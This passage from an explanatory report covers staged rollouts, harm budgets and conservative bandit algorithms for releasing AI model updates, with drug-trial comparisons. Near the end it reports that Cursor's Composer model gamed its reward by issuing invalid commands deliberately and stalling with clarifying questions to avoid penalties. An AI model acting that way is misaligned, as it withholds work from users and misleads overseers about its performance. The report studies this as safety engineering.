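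Teams also disagree about whether they may change the candidate between stages. Mao and Bojinov explain that LinkedIn's teams often improve a feature after an early stage and, if the change is minor, continue without starting again. Over seven months this added an estimated 20% to the improvement in one of the company's main metrics. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* instead treats each changed version as a new candidate, because the altered agent is no longer the one that passed the tests. The stricter rule seems right for language models, because a change that looks minor, such as Anthropic's 100-word instruction, can have unexpected effects.

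### Calculating the next stage from a budget

Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, replaced the fixed percentages with an algorithm that works out each stage from the results so far. They imagine two outcomes for every user, Y(1) with the new version and Y(0) with the old one. The cost of stage t is the summed difference over the users who received the new version:

r_t = Σ (Y(1) − Y(0))

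A negative sum means that the new version did harm. The total cost R is the sum over all stages. Before the release starts, the team chooses a budget B, which is a negative number, and a tolerance δ, which is the chance of overspending it will accept. The release must satisfy

P(R > B) ≥ 1 − δ

No user receives both versions, so the algorithm uses the comparison group to estimate what the exposed users would have experienced otherwise.

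It first splits the tolerance across the stages. Suppose that stage t has a chance of at most Δ_t of breaking the budget, given that no earlier stage has broken it. The chance that the budget survives every stage is then at least

(1 − Δ_1) × (1 − Δ_2) × … × (1 − Δ_T)

so the team needs this product to be at least 1 − δ. With a tolerance of 5% and ten equal stages, each stage gets about 0.51%. A team that does not know how many stages it will need can use shrinking allowances, such as 3.1%, 0.8% and 0.3%, which never use up more than 5% however long the release runs. It can also hold back part of the budget for later.

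The algorithm then decides how many users, m, should receive the new version in the next stage. It models outcomes with a normal distribution (a bell curve) whose average is unknown for each version. After each stage, it combines its starting assumptions with the results to get a posterior, which describes how likely each possible average now is. It uses the posterior to predict the total cost after the next stage.

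The expected change in cost is proportional to m. The variance of the prediction has one part proportional to m, from chance differences between users, and another proportional to m², because any error in the estimated average affects every user at once. To keep the risk of overspending at 0.51%, the expected total must be at least 2.57 standard deviations on the safe side of the budget. Squaring both sides of this condition removes the square root in the standard deviation and gives a quadratic equation in m, which a computer solves immediately. Otherwise the team would have to simulate many releases for each possible m, because overspending is rare.

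The algorithm chooses the largest m that meets the condition, up to half of the users. If even the smallest stage would be too risky, it gives the new version to nobody.

Li and colleagues tested this with ten stages of 500 users and a budget of −500. For each version they set the variance between users at 10 and the starting uncertainty about the average at a variance of 100. With a tolerance of 5%, the condition for the first stage is

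500 = 2.57 × √(200m² + 20m)

which gives m = 13. If those 13 users and the comparison group then show a loss of exactly 1 point per user, the second stage can have about 140. The new version is harmful in both stages, but the first results have made a far worse loss unlikely, so the algorithm can plan how to spend the remaining budget.

### When the calculation holds

The algorithm exceeded its budget in about 1.2% of 5,000 simulated releases, below the 5% tolerance. The result was similar when the outcomes were yes-or-no answers or included occasional extreme values. The algorithm therefore leaves some of the budget unused, which slows the release a little.

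The algorithm failed to control the risk when the new version got worse from stage to stage. It plans each stage assuming that the next users will have similar outcomes to earlier ones, so it kept underestimating the harm. The proof for more general outcomes assumes that the new version's effect stays roughly constant or improves.

An AI developer can break this condition by keeping vulnerable people out of the early stages to protect them. In the running example, if those stages exclude people in a mental health crisis, the candidate's rate doubles when the team admits everyone. The rate could also rise as users discover how to misuse the candidate. A team should therefore give each newly admitted group its own small first stage and a reserved part of the budget.

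Li and colleagues also applied the algorithm to figures from a real six-stage release at LinkedIn. The company's data scientists had chosen their schedule without a budget, but it roughly matched the one the algorithm produced when it held back some of the budget for later. A team could use the same calculation to find out how much harm its existing schedule allows, even if no one chose that amount.

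### How Uber and LinkedIn enlarge a release

*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system at Uber. In its example, the new version's share of users grows from 1% to 5%, 20%, 50% and 100%, one day at a time. While the share is small, Uber compares those users with an equally small group on the old version and leaves out everyone else. This prevents a misleading result when the share changes. Suppose the candidate gets 1% of traffic on Friday and 50% on Saturday, when people ask riskier questions. Its combined record would come almost entirely from Saturday, so it would look worse than an identical version that had served most of Friday's users.

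Zhao and colleagues also built a risk-based rule that chooses the largest next stage for which the chance of losing more than a set amount stays below 10%. It allows that 10% chance at every stage, whereas Li and colleagues divide one tolerance among all the stages. With a loss averaging 5% added to the new version, the rule exceeded its loss limit in 10.05% of 200 test releases on artificial data and in 12% of releases on real Uber data. Fixed timetables were less predictable, exceeding the limit in 5% to 22% of releases, depending on the speed and the data. On the real data, the rule brought harmless features to full release in 52 hours on average, compared with 67 for the slower timetable.

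LinkedIn's system multiplies the size of the effect by the share of users affected and by the next stage's share of traffic. If the result is below the daily tolerance set by the metric's owners, the system recommends the larger stage. The formula sets a minimum for each share, so a very bad effect counts as too risky even when few people would experience it.

Xu and colleagues replayed this procedure on 484 past experiments. It flagged 29% as too risky before they reached 50% of users, including 9% at the 1% stage and 13% at the 25% stage. For the rest, it cut the time to reach 50% of users by about half.

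Some of LinkedIn's settings are wrong for irreversible harm. They allow up to a 20% chance of enlarging a release whose risk is over the limit, but only a 1% chance of holding back a safe one. If the test is still undecided after seven days, the system recommends going ahead. Xu and colleagues defend the error rates on the grounds that LinkedIn can identify bad experiments quickly. A team worried about dangerous medical advice cannot identify harm that quickly, and the rarest harms are the most likely to leave the test undecided. Such a team should swap the two error rates and stay at the current stage when the evidence is unclear.

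Recent work on AI models uses similar stages with different checks. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) puts a new model through an offline check and shadow traffic, then gives it a capped share of real traffic. If the model stays within agreed limits for a set period at the cap, it takes over completely. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) proposes automatic rollback for agents when there are signs of leaked data or unusual tool-call patterns. Both could catch a change in behaviour before anyone reports harm, but the length of the set period still determines how rare a harm the trial can detect.

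### Counting severe outputs separately

Methods based on averages and normal distributions work well for clicks. If one user in ten clicks a button, a stage of 500 users produces about 50 clicks, and the total approximately follows a normal distribution. Severe outputs are so rare that the same stage would almost certainly contain none.

This can make an automated schedule badly wrong. If the candidate and the current version in the running example each handle 10,000 conversations in the first stage, there is a 45% chance that neither gives a severe output. In that case, an algorithm that estimates variability from the results finds no difference between the versions and no variation, so it approves the largest stage available. At 50% of traffic, the candidate would add 200 severe outputs a day.

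Li and colleagues offer a version for outcomes that do not follow a normal distribution. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits the chance of an extreme result using only the mean and variance. This version is much more cautious. For a stage with a 0.51% allowance, the expected total must be 13.9 standard deviations on the safe side of the budget instead of 2.57. It still needs a mean and a variance, and after a stage with no severe outputs, these depend almost entirely on what the team assumed beforehand.

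For severe outputs, it is simpler to divide the harm limit by the highest plausible rate, as before, and to update that rate after each stage. Suppose the limit is 20 extra severe outputs and the worst plausible rate is 10 extra per 100,000, perhaps because replay forecast 4 and the team added a margin. Then

20 / (10 / 100,000) = 200,000

The candidate may have at most 200,000 exposures before the next look at the results. It would reach that number in two days at 1% of traffic, or in 29 minutes at full release. In the worst case, those exposures would cause 20 extra severe outputs on average, and the number would exceed 20 about 44% of the time. A team that wants a 95% chance of having no more than 20 should stop at about 140,000 exposures.

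After the stage, the team counts the severe outputs and recalculates. The next table assumes that the team recognises every severe output and knows that the current version's rate is 2 per 100,000. The highest plausible rate is the rate at which a count that low or lower would occur only 5% of the time.

| Exposures so far | Severe outputs counted | Highest plausible extra rate per 100,000 | Total exposures the limit allows |
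|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (faulty candidate) | 12 | 7.7 | 260,000 |
| 200,000 (sound candidate) | 4 | 2.6 | 780,000 |
| 700,000 (sound candidate) | 14 | 1.1 | 1.8 million |
| 1.7 million (sound candidate) | 34 | 0.7 | 3.0 million |

The faulty candidate can have only 60,000 more exposures, and its 12 severe outputs, when 4 would be expected at the baseline rate, are reason enough to stop the trial anyway. A candidate exactly as good as the current version can move to 5% for a day and then to 10% for a day.

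Under this limit, even the sound candidate can have at most about 6 million exposures, less than one day of full traffic. Quadrupling the exposures only halves the uncertainty about the rate, so the possible extra harm over those exposures doubles. At 6 million exposures, the candidate could still plausibly add about 30 severe outputs a day after a full release. More counting within the limit of 20 cannot settle this, so the team has to decide whether the update's benefits justify the remaining doubt. It should do so openly, before the last increase.

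Average quality still needs its own test, so a team can calculate one stage size from average quality and another from severe outputs, then use the smaller. Zhao and colleagues suggest the same approach for a release with several important metrics.

### Leaving time for harm to show

All these calculations assume that the harm from one stage becomes known before the next stage begins. Drug testing shows what can happen when it does not. The comparison is relevant because *Short-lived High-volume Multi-A(rmed)/B(andits) Testing* (2023) traces staged releases in software back to the phases of clinical trials.

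On 13 March 2006, researchers at a private unit on a London hospital site gave a new antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men and a placebo to two others. Animals had tolerated a dose 500 times larger. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that the infusions began ten minutes apart, so the last began 70 minutes after the first. The first severe headaches came 50 to 90 minutes after infusion. Within 12 to 16 hours, all six men given the drug were critically ill, with lung injury and failing kidneys.

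In the TGN1412 drug trial, the first volunteer was already showing symptoms when the last received the drug (Attarwala, 2010). All six survived, but *Living in LALA land?* notes that some had permanent injuries. If the researchers had waited two hours after the first dose, they would probably have harmed one man instead of six. The trial in effect had a single stage, because giving all the infusions took about as long as the harm took to appear.

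A British expert group then recommended giving the first dose of such drugs to one person and leaving enough time for reactions to appear, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) now generally expects this. EMA's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* bases the waiting time on how the drug acts and how uncertain its effects are. Researchers must review the data before dosing the rest of the group, and again before moving to the next group. They may extend a review in response to new data, but they must formally change the trial plan to shorten one before a higher dose. AI developers could easily adopt that last rule, which would be useful because most of the pressure near a launch date is to shorten the wait.

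In the running example, a severe output takes two days on average to come to light. If an undiscovered harm has the same chance of surfacing each day, only 63% will have surfaced after two days, and 95% after six. The team could run the candidate at 1% for two days, return everyone to the current version, and wait six days before deciding on the next stage. Keeping the candidate at 1% during the wait would add 600,000 exposures, three times the 200,000 the team had allowed itself. Mao and Bojinov note that most technology companies keep users on a new version so that the product feels consistent. A pause gives up that consistency, but this seems a minor drawback when the harm is permanent.

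Some harms appear too slowly for any practical pause between stages to reveal them. Attarwala also describes fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B. A pilot study of 43 patients, treated for two or four weeks, showed no liver damage on first examination. In the thirteenth week of the next trial, a patient's liver began to fail, and the researchers stopped the trial. Seven more patients developed severe liver damage after they had stopped taking the drug. Five of them died and the other two needed transplants.

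The invented football match in the Birmingham police report was also not discovered for many weeks. A developer cannot wait that long after every stage, but it can keep following the earliest users while the trial grows. EMA expects drug researchers to do this, because they may decide to continue based on 48 hours of data and then see a reaction seven days after a dose. LinkedIn sometimes keeps about 5% of users on the old version for more than a month after a release. An AI developer could do the same to look for harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on the assistant, although most users would by then have the new version.

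### What a slow release costs

The main argument against this caution is that it delays the benefits of good updates. Xu and colleagues add that a slow trial can do more damage than a fast one. In their example of a change that cuts revenue by 1%, testing on 10% of users for two weeks would lose more money than testing on 50% for two days, and would still not detect the loss.

Enlarging a trial in stages works for harms that appear immediately. When harm takes time to appear, a trial that grows quickly adds many more exposures during the delay. Rapid growth is therefore much riskier when a fault produces bad medical advice than when it produces error messages.

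Delay has the highest price when, as in the earlier example, the update should halve the current version's severe outputs. That would prevent 100 a day at full release. Suppose there is a probability p that the update instead has a hidden fault and adds 4 per 100,000, or 400 a day, for the two days the team needs to notice. A full release now causes 800 extra severe outputs if the update is faulty. A first stage of two days, followed by a six-day wait, leaves about 800 severe outputs unprevented if the update is sound. Staging is better on average only if

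p × 800 > (1 − p) × 800

which means that the update is more likely than not to be faulty. Few teams would release such an update at all, so on these numbers a safety fix should go out at once.

If the same update only made answers livelier, delaying it would cause no additional severe outputs, so staging would be worthwhile even at a small p. With a 1% chance of a fault, an immediate release would cause 8 severe outputs on average. The team would have to weigh those 8 against giving everyone outside the trial slightly better answers eight days sooner.

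*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows how to convert such a judgement into an amount of evidence. The team states how many times worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If the answer is 100, and the team initially considers the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe, it needs at least 9,204 tests without a failure for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 for a rate of 1 in 10,000. The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the ratio, so raising the ratio from 100 to 1,000 requires about half as many tests again, whereas a harm ten times rarer requires ten times as many. People who disagree strongly about how harmful delay is may therefore agree on roughly how long to test, and they can gather much of the evidence in replay.

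The calculation overstates the case for releasing a fix at once if the fix is part of a larger update. Retraining a model to remove one fault may introduce others, some much worse than 4 per 100,000, and a team in a hurry could describe almost any update as a safety improvement. The team can often separate the fix from the rest of the update. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a screening system in which developers never alter a released detector. They add a new one alongside it, move customers over gradually, and can return them to the old one immediately. This lets them release an urgent fix without the long quality checks of a conventional release.

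A developer that learns the current version is giving a dangerous dose could add that dose to the screen the same day, and still take the retrained model through its stages at the normal pace. The new screen could also do harm, for example by blocking a correct dose that a parent needs urgently. But it changes far fewer answers than a new model would, and the team can check it on recorded conversations within hours.

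## Sending more traffic to the better version without falling below the current one

A staged rollout keeps the candidate's share of traffic fixed until the next decision. Even if the candidate proves better or worse within an hour, some users keep getting the worse version until the stage ends. An algorithm can instead adjust the split after every conversation, but without constraints it would experiment heavily at the start, when it has the least data. Conservative exploration lets the algorithm try new options only while total performance provably stays near or above the baseline.

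### Learning from one result at a time

Dividing traffic between model versions can be treated as a multi-armed bandit problem. In each round, an algorithm picks one of several options and receives a reward for that option only. In a live trial, the options are versions of the model, a round is a conversation, and the reward might be a satisfaction score between 0 and 1. An algorithm that always picks the version with the best record may never discover a better one, so it has to use some conversations to test versions it has little data on. Its regret is how much less total reward it receives than it would have by using the best version throughout.

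A standard method, UCB (upper confidence bound), puts a range around each version's average score, wide at first and narrower as results come in, and picks the version whose range reaches highest. Suppose the current version averages 0.50, and a new one has averaged 0.45 so far with a margin of 0.20 either way. The new version's true average could be as high as 0.65, so UCB tries it again. If it really is worse, the top of its range eventually falls below 0.50 and UCB drops it. This works well in the long run, but UCB doesn't favour the version that already works, so a developer with four untested versions would send them most of its traffic at first.

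### Conservative UCB, step by step

The remedy in *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) is to treat one option as the default and set a floor under the total reward. The paper's example is an invented company that wants to try new website designs but cannot afford to be more than 10% below its usual revenue at any moment. If μ₀ is the default's average reward and α is the share the company can afford to lose, then after every round t the algorithm must satisfy

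total of the average rewards of the options chosen ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

The amount by which the left side exceeds the right is the budget. Choosing the default always adds α × μ₀ to it. Choosing an option whose average is below (1 − α) × μ₀ reduces it. The algorithm, Conservative UCB, repeats these steps in every round:

1. Calculate the highest and lowest plausible average for each option. The default has a long record, so both of its values equal μ₀. An untried option has a lowest value of 0.
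2. Propose the option with the highest plausible average, as ordinary UCB would.
3. Work out the budget pessimistically. Credit every past round, and the proposed one, with the lowest plausible average of the option concerned, and subtract the floor.
4. If the result is zero or more, use the proposed option. If not, use the default.
5. Record the reward and update that option's average.

If α = 0.1 and the current version scores 0.5, the floor rises by 0.45 per conversation. In the first conversation, the untested candidate might score 0, which would put the budget at −0.45, so the algorithm uses the current version and adds 0.05 to the budget. After nine such conversations, the budget is 0.45. The algorithm then tries the candidate in the tenth, because even a score of 0 would leave the total exactly on the floor.

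At first, the candidate gets one conversation in ten, however it performs. This is the same as a 10% stage, and in general a tolerance of α allows a starting share of α. As scores arrive, though, the candidate's lowest plausible average rises above 0. Step 3 applies the new value to past conversations too, so they count less against the tolerance. Suppose the candidate's true average is 0.6, and the algorithm uses the simpler of the paper's two formulas for the margins, with a 5% chance of error. If the scores run close to that average, the algorithm sends about 1,500 conversations in total to the current version, and after roughly 2,100 conversations overall it sends all of them to the candidate.

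With the chosen probability, the floor holds at every moment. It applies to the options' average rewards, so bad luck in individual conversations can still push the actual total below it. Wu and colleagues also cover the case where the developer does not know the default's exact average reward, and the regret bound stays of the same order.

### What the floor costs

With n rounds and K alternatives to the default, the regret of Conservative UCB is at most of the order of

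√(n × K × L) + K × L / (α × μ₀)

where L grows only logarithmically with n. Ordinary UCB already pays the first term, so the second is the price of the floor.

A simpler way to respect the floor is to use only the default until the savings could cover the worst losses ordinary UCB might cause, and then explore freely. Wu and colleagues call this BudgetFirst and show that the floor then multiplies the regret by about 1 / (α × μ₀), whereas in Conservative UCB it only adds a term. With α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5, that factor is 20. With four alternatives and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, BudgetFirst uses only the default for about 40,000 rounds, losing reward in each one if an alternative is better. Conservative UCB has a regret of about 2,000 from learning plus 80 for the floor.

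The same paper proves that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. An added loss on the order of K / (α × μ₀) is unavoidable, even if the floor applies only to the final total. In the paper's simulations, the default had an average reward of 0.5, one alternative had 0.6, and three had 0.4. Over time, Conservative UCB did nearly as well as ordinary UCB. A method that guarantees the floor only for the final total learned faster, but it fell below the floor in the early rounds.

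In practice, Conservative UCB tends to use the default for longer than it needs to. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, tested a version that was given the true budget, and its regret was almost the same as that of ordinary UCB. So the floor adds little regret, and most of the delay comes from estimating the budget too pessimistically. Their improved algorithm estimates past performance from the rewards it received, with an allowance for random variation. It also checks every option, not only the most promising one, so when that one is too risky it can often use another that is safe and still informative.

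Garcelon and colleagues also loosen the rule so that the algorithm has to be above the floor only at set checkpoints, such as every few days. The less frequent the checkpoints, the less the floor slows learning. This is sensible for revenue, because a company can earn back losses later, but it would be a poor rule for irreversible harm, since it allows more of that harm between checks.

### When the better version depends on the question

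A candidate may be better at programming questions and worse at medical ones. Contextual bandits account for this by using a description of each conversation to choose a version. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, describe each combination of situation and option by a list of d numbers and assume that the expected reward is a weighted sum of them. The algorithm does not know the weights, but it keeps a set of values consistent with the results so far. It proposes the option that looks best under the most favourable weights in that set, and uses it only if the floor would hold under the least favourable ones.

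The loss from caution in this method does not grow with time, whereas in Conservative UCB it grows logarithmically, but it may still be large. With ten numbers describing each conversation, the 0.5 and 0.1 used above and every other constant set to 1, the proof's upper limit on conversations with the default is more than 90 million, or nine days of all the traffic in the running example. The real number is probably far lower, because such proofs cover the worst case, but a developer could not promise a lower one from the theory alone.

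The floor also applies to the total score across all subjects. Suppose the candidate scores 0.1 higher on programming, which makes up half the traffic, and 0.4 lower on medical questions, which make up a tenth. The average rises by 0.01, so the candidate stays above the floor even though its medical answers are much worse. A contextual algorithm should eventually learn to keep medical questions on the current version, provided the scores reflect the problem. Until then, gains on programming offset the losses on medical questions. A developer could prevent this by setting a separate floor for each subject.

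### When a bad state outlasts the fallback

Bandit theory assumes that an action in one round doesn't affect the next, but an agent's actions change the situations it faces later. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) extends the floor to this setting and tests it on managing a small stockroom. A manager who tries a new ordering rule and runs out of stock can return to the old rule the next month, but starts with empty shelves. Using the default always adds to the budget in a bandit, but here the default may at first earn less than it would have without the experiment, so returning to it may not immediately make up the loss.

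Garcelon and colleagues define the floor by comparing the expected rewards of the policies their algorithm has used with the expected rewards of the baseline over the same period. A floor based on actual rewards would not work, because even the best possible policy could fall below it through bad luck. In the stockroom, the baseline earned 0.565 per month on average and the best policy 0.603. Over 100 simulated runs, their algorithm never fell below the floor. An unconstrained algorithm fell below it a substantial part of the time in the first 15,000 steps, especially when the tolerance was small.

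The number of steps on the baseline can grow with the square root of time, which is more than in a bandit. The proof also assumes ergodicity, which means that the system eventually gets from any state to any other whatever policy it follows, so no damage is permanent. Empty shelves can be restocked, but an agent that has deleted the only copy of a database cannot recover it. The theory therefore doesn't cover irreversible harm, where a fallback helps least and where Plaut and colleagues rely on a mentor.

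Another version of the problem divides time into episodes of fixed length that all begin in the same state. This suits separate chats, which mostly start afresh, better than agents whose changes to a computer last. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) works in this setting without a model of how the world responds. Before running a new policy, its method estimates the policy's value by reweighting the records of earlier ones, and it runs the policy only if a pessimistic estimate of the total stays above the floor. The new policy must not differ too much from the earlier ones. Since the weights are products of many probabilities, long texts would cause the same trouble here as in off-policy evaluation.

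### When users compare two answers

People find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to score one, and developers already use such choices to train models. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, October 2026) adapts the floor to this kind of feedback. A comparison indicates only how much better one answer is than another, so the algorithm can't add up absolute rewards. The paper shows that using the contextual algorithm's safety check unchanged can make regret grow in proportion to time, which means the algorithm never really learns.

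An option's score is its probability of beating the best one available, which is at most one half, and a pair's score is that of its better member. The sum of the pairs' scores must stay above 1 − α times the baseline's sum, and the margin above that limit is the algorithm's budget. When the budget runs low, the algorithm shows the baseline next to a promising option about which the user's choice will be informative. This pair scores at least as high as the baseline, whatever the other answer is. Showing the baseline next to itself would also be safe, but the user's choice would be random and provide no information. If the baseline's score is 0.4 and the tolerance α is 5%, each fallback adds at least 0.02 to the budget.

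In simulations of 10,000 rounds that required at least 95% of the baseline's score, a standard algorithm fell to 84% and stayed below the required level for about the first 100 rounds. The conservative version never fell below 99%, but its regret was 1.39 times that of the standard algorithm. Always using the baseline led to 3.5 times the regret of the conservative version. In a harder setting, the conservative version had 2.69 times the regret of the standard algorithm. Deb and colleagues set the safety margins smaller than the proofs require, so the method worked in these simulations, but the results do not confirm the guarantee.

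### Why the floor does not limit severe harm

In the running example, where the reward is satisfaction, the candidate stays above the floor even though it harms more people irreversibly. The current version scores 0.50 on average and the candidate 0.51, but the candidate gives 6 severe outputs per 100,000 conversations instead of 2. Over 100,000 conversations, the candidate gains 1,000 points. One conversation can lose at most one point, so the 4 extra severe outputs can subtract at most 4 points, and the gain is 250 times as large.

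Under the same assumptions, Conservative UCB would send all traffic to the candidate after about 10,000 conversations, which would take less than a minute and a half if scores arrived immediately. The candidate would have handled about half of those conversations, with about a 75% chance of not having produced a single severe output. It would then cause 400 extra severe outputs a day, while each conversation added 0.06 to the budget. Thousands of scores arrive within minutes, but severe outputs are discovered a few at a time over days, so an algorithm that follows the scores would finish shifting traffic before there was evidence of harm.

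One response is to include the harm in the reward. To cancel a gain of 0.01 per conversation, a severe output would have to count for a loss of at least 250 points. The worst result of a single conversation would then be a loss of 250 points instead of none, and the pessimistic check would have to allow for it. At 0.05 points a round, the algorithm would need about 5,000 conversations with the current version before it could try the candidate once. At that share of 0.02%, the 200,000 exposures from the stage calculation would take about 100 days. The algorithm would at least be cautious for the right reason, the possibility of severe harm. But 250 is only the break-even point, so someone still has to decide how many slightly better conversations are worth one poisoned child, and the total reward still allows enough small gains to offset that harm.

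Another weakness of the rule for pairs is that the user reads both answers. Suppose 100,000 users each see one answer from the current version and one from the candidate. Every pair includes the current version's answer, so all 100,000 count as safe. But the users read 8 severe answers, compared with 2 if they had seen only the current version's. Scoring a pair by its better answer makes sense for films or restaurants, where a person can ignore the bad suggestion, but less sense when a parent sees two doses and cannot tell which is right. Seeing two different doses might make the parent check, which is better than seeing a single confident wrong answer, but we can't count on that.

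The fallback makes this worse because it adds an uncertain answer when the algorithm has least room for error. Deb and colleagues leave open a stricter rule that would require every pair, not just the sum, to meet the bar. A pair that contains the baseline would still pass, unless pairs were also scored by their worse answer. In that case, the informative fallback would no longer be sure to pass, and the algorithm would learn more slowly.

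### Limits on the harm itself

A better reply is to record harm as a separate signal, usually called the cost, and to limit it directly. The algorithm still looks for the highest reward, but no amount of reward can pay for too much cost. Researchers differ over what the limit should apply to:

| What the limit applies to | What it controls | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward, as in Conservative UCB | The sum over all conversations | Good results elsewhere can outweigh a severe harm |
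| Total or average cost | The sum of harm over the trial | Harm can be concentrated in a few conversations |
| Expected cost in each round | The average harm of each choice | A choice that is harmless on average can go badly wrong |
| Realised cost in each round | The harm that actually occurs, except with a small probability | Over millions of rounds, a small probability still affects many people |

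*Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, August 2026) gives an algorithm for the last of these. Its main example is choosing a drug dose. A larger dose brings more benefit and more side effects, and makes both less predictable. Suppose that at full dose a patient's side effects average 0.3 on some scale, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that anything above 0.5 is dangerous. A limit of 0.5 on average side effects would permit the full dose, but if the variation follows a bell curve, about 16% of patients would still exceed 0.5.

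Dragazis and Pacchiano require instead that the actual cost stay below the limit τ with probability at least 1 − δ. For this it is enough that

effect of the dose × (expected cost at full dose + κ × √(2 × ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ

where κ is the size of the random variation. With δ at 1%, the second part in the brackets is about 0.61, so the effect of the dose may be at most 0.5 / 0.91, or 55% of the full effect. The algorithm does not know a patient's expected cost in advance, so it uses the highest value consistent with earlier results. For the benefit, it uses the most optimistic plausible value, which keeps it exploring.

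In their simulations, the cost exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds, compared with 13% to 24% for a method that limited only the expected cost. This is a large improvement, but the running example requires much lower rates. If 0.02% of the candidate's conversations ended in severe harm, that would be 20 cases per 100,000, ten times the current version's rate. A developer can choose a smaller δ, and in the formula, lowering δ from 1% to one in ten million reduces the permitted effect only from 55% to about 35%.

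Guaranteeing that results don't fall below the current version's requires little sacrifice because the proof assumes that random variation is sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme results are at least as rare as under a bell curve of known width. Harm from an assistant is distributed very differently, with none in nearly every conversation and an enormous amount in a few. Any harm with an upper limit formally satisfies the assumption, but if the developer knows nothing else about it, the width has to reflect the worst possible case, which reduces the share of traffic the new version is allowed to receive.

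Other assumptions are also hard to meet. The algorithm needs the relationship between dose and effect in advance, and a measurement of the harm in each round. It also assumes that a dose of zero is safe, but refusals and the current version can both cause harm. Text has no dose, because even if the candidate gets only 1% of the traffic, each user sent to it receives a full answer. The idea fits agents better, because a developer can limit the size of each payment an agent makes or the number of records it changes in one task.

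For a language model, the practical solution is probably to use the scores to allocate traffic, but only up to a limit that doesn't depend on them. If the harm limit allows 200,000 exposures before the next review, a bandit algorithm may choose which conversations the candidate gets, but it has to stop at 200,000 however good the scores are. With a single candidate, there is then little reason to use a bandit, since a fixed random split gives a cleaner comparison. With five candidates, a bandit helps because it can quickly stop sending users to the plainly bad ones. But it doesn't speed up the search for rare harm in the rest, because each needs its own millions of conversations.

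### What language-model developers use

Bandit methods have been applied to language models mainly in routing, where a service chooses a model for each request. *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs* (Li and Li, 2025) considers a provider that can keep only a limited number of models running while new ones keep appearing. Its algorithm, StageRoute, chooses which models to run at fixed update points and divides requests among them between updates. It tries to maximise quality while keeping the average price per request within a budget and each model within its capacity. Li and Li tested it in simulations and on RouterBench, a collection of recorded scores and prices for many models.

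StageRoute assumes the lowest plausible price for each model, so it may overspend on an unfamiliar one until its estimate improves. Later savings can make up for this because the budget applies to the long-run average, but the same approach would be wrong for harm that cannot be undone. StageRoute also has no default model, and starting an untested model can mean shutting down a reliable one until the next update, leaving the service with nothing to fall back on. Its capacity limit would be useful in a live trial, though, because it caps the probability that a request goes to each model. A developer could set it at 1% for a candidate regardless of its scores. Li and Li compare StageRoute with ten earlier routing systems on features such as budgets and capacity, but the features they list do not include a minimum performance level relative to a current model.

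Some developers go further than routing and retrain the model on live feedback. The code editor company Cursor does this for Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores -0.25 and showing nothing scores 0, so a suggestion is worth showing if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor releases a new version to users, collects their reactions for the next training step and repeats this every one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often.

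The account doesn't describe a floor or a harm limit, but the risk for this product is mostly small because its users are programmers, and a suggestion changes nothing unless they press a key to accept it. However, an accepted suggestion with a hidden security flaw earns the same 0.75 reward as a good one.

In March 2026, Cursor described the same approach for Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. Before each release, it runs a set of tests to check for significant regressions. In A/B tests, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

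The model also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, which avoided the penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the team noticed the drop in monitoring and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks easier to catch, since real users complain when the work does not get done. This is convincing for a model that avoids work, but not for a fault that users like or never notice, which live training would make more common.

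Conservative UCB also assumes that each option's average reward stays the same, which isn't true of a model that changes every few hours. Wu and colleagues give a version that works for any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1, as long as the default's reward is constant. It tries something new only when the rewards already received would keep the total above the floor even if the next one were 0. This version would protect average quality through continuous updates, but its guaranteed limit on lost reward is higher, with 1 / (α × μ₀)² in place of 1 / (α × μ₀), or 400 instead of 20 in the example above.

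Severe harm is harder to protect against at this pace. In the running example, a version that served all users for five hours would handle about 2 million conversations, fewer than the 3 million needed for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million harm. If severe outputs take two days to discover, nine or ten newer versions will have followed, each trained on reactions to the one before. The team would then have to work out which version introduced the fault, because returning to the previous one would not remove it. For a product whose errors can do lasting damage, the time it takes to discover harm should therefore set the pace of updates, however quickly the scores come in.

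## Measuring harm that users do not report

The stage sizes and harm limits above work only if somebody recognises harmful outputs. During a live trial, developers mostly see ratings, complaints and usage, all of which can look good while an update does harm. The best-documented case is a GPT-4o update that passed an A/B test with real users before OpenAI withdrew it in April 2025.

### How the GPT-4o update reached everyone

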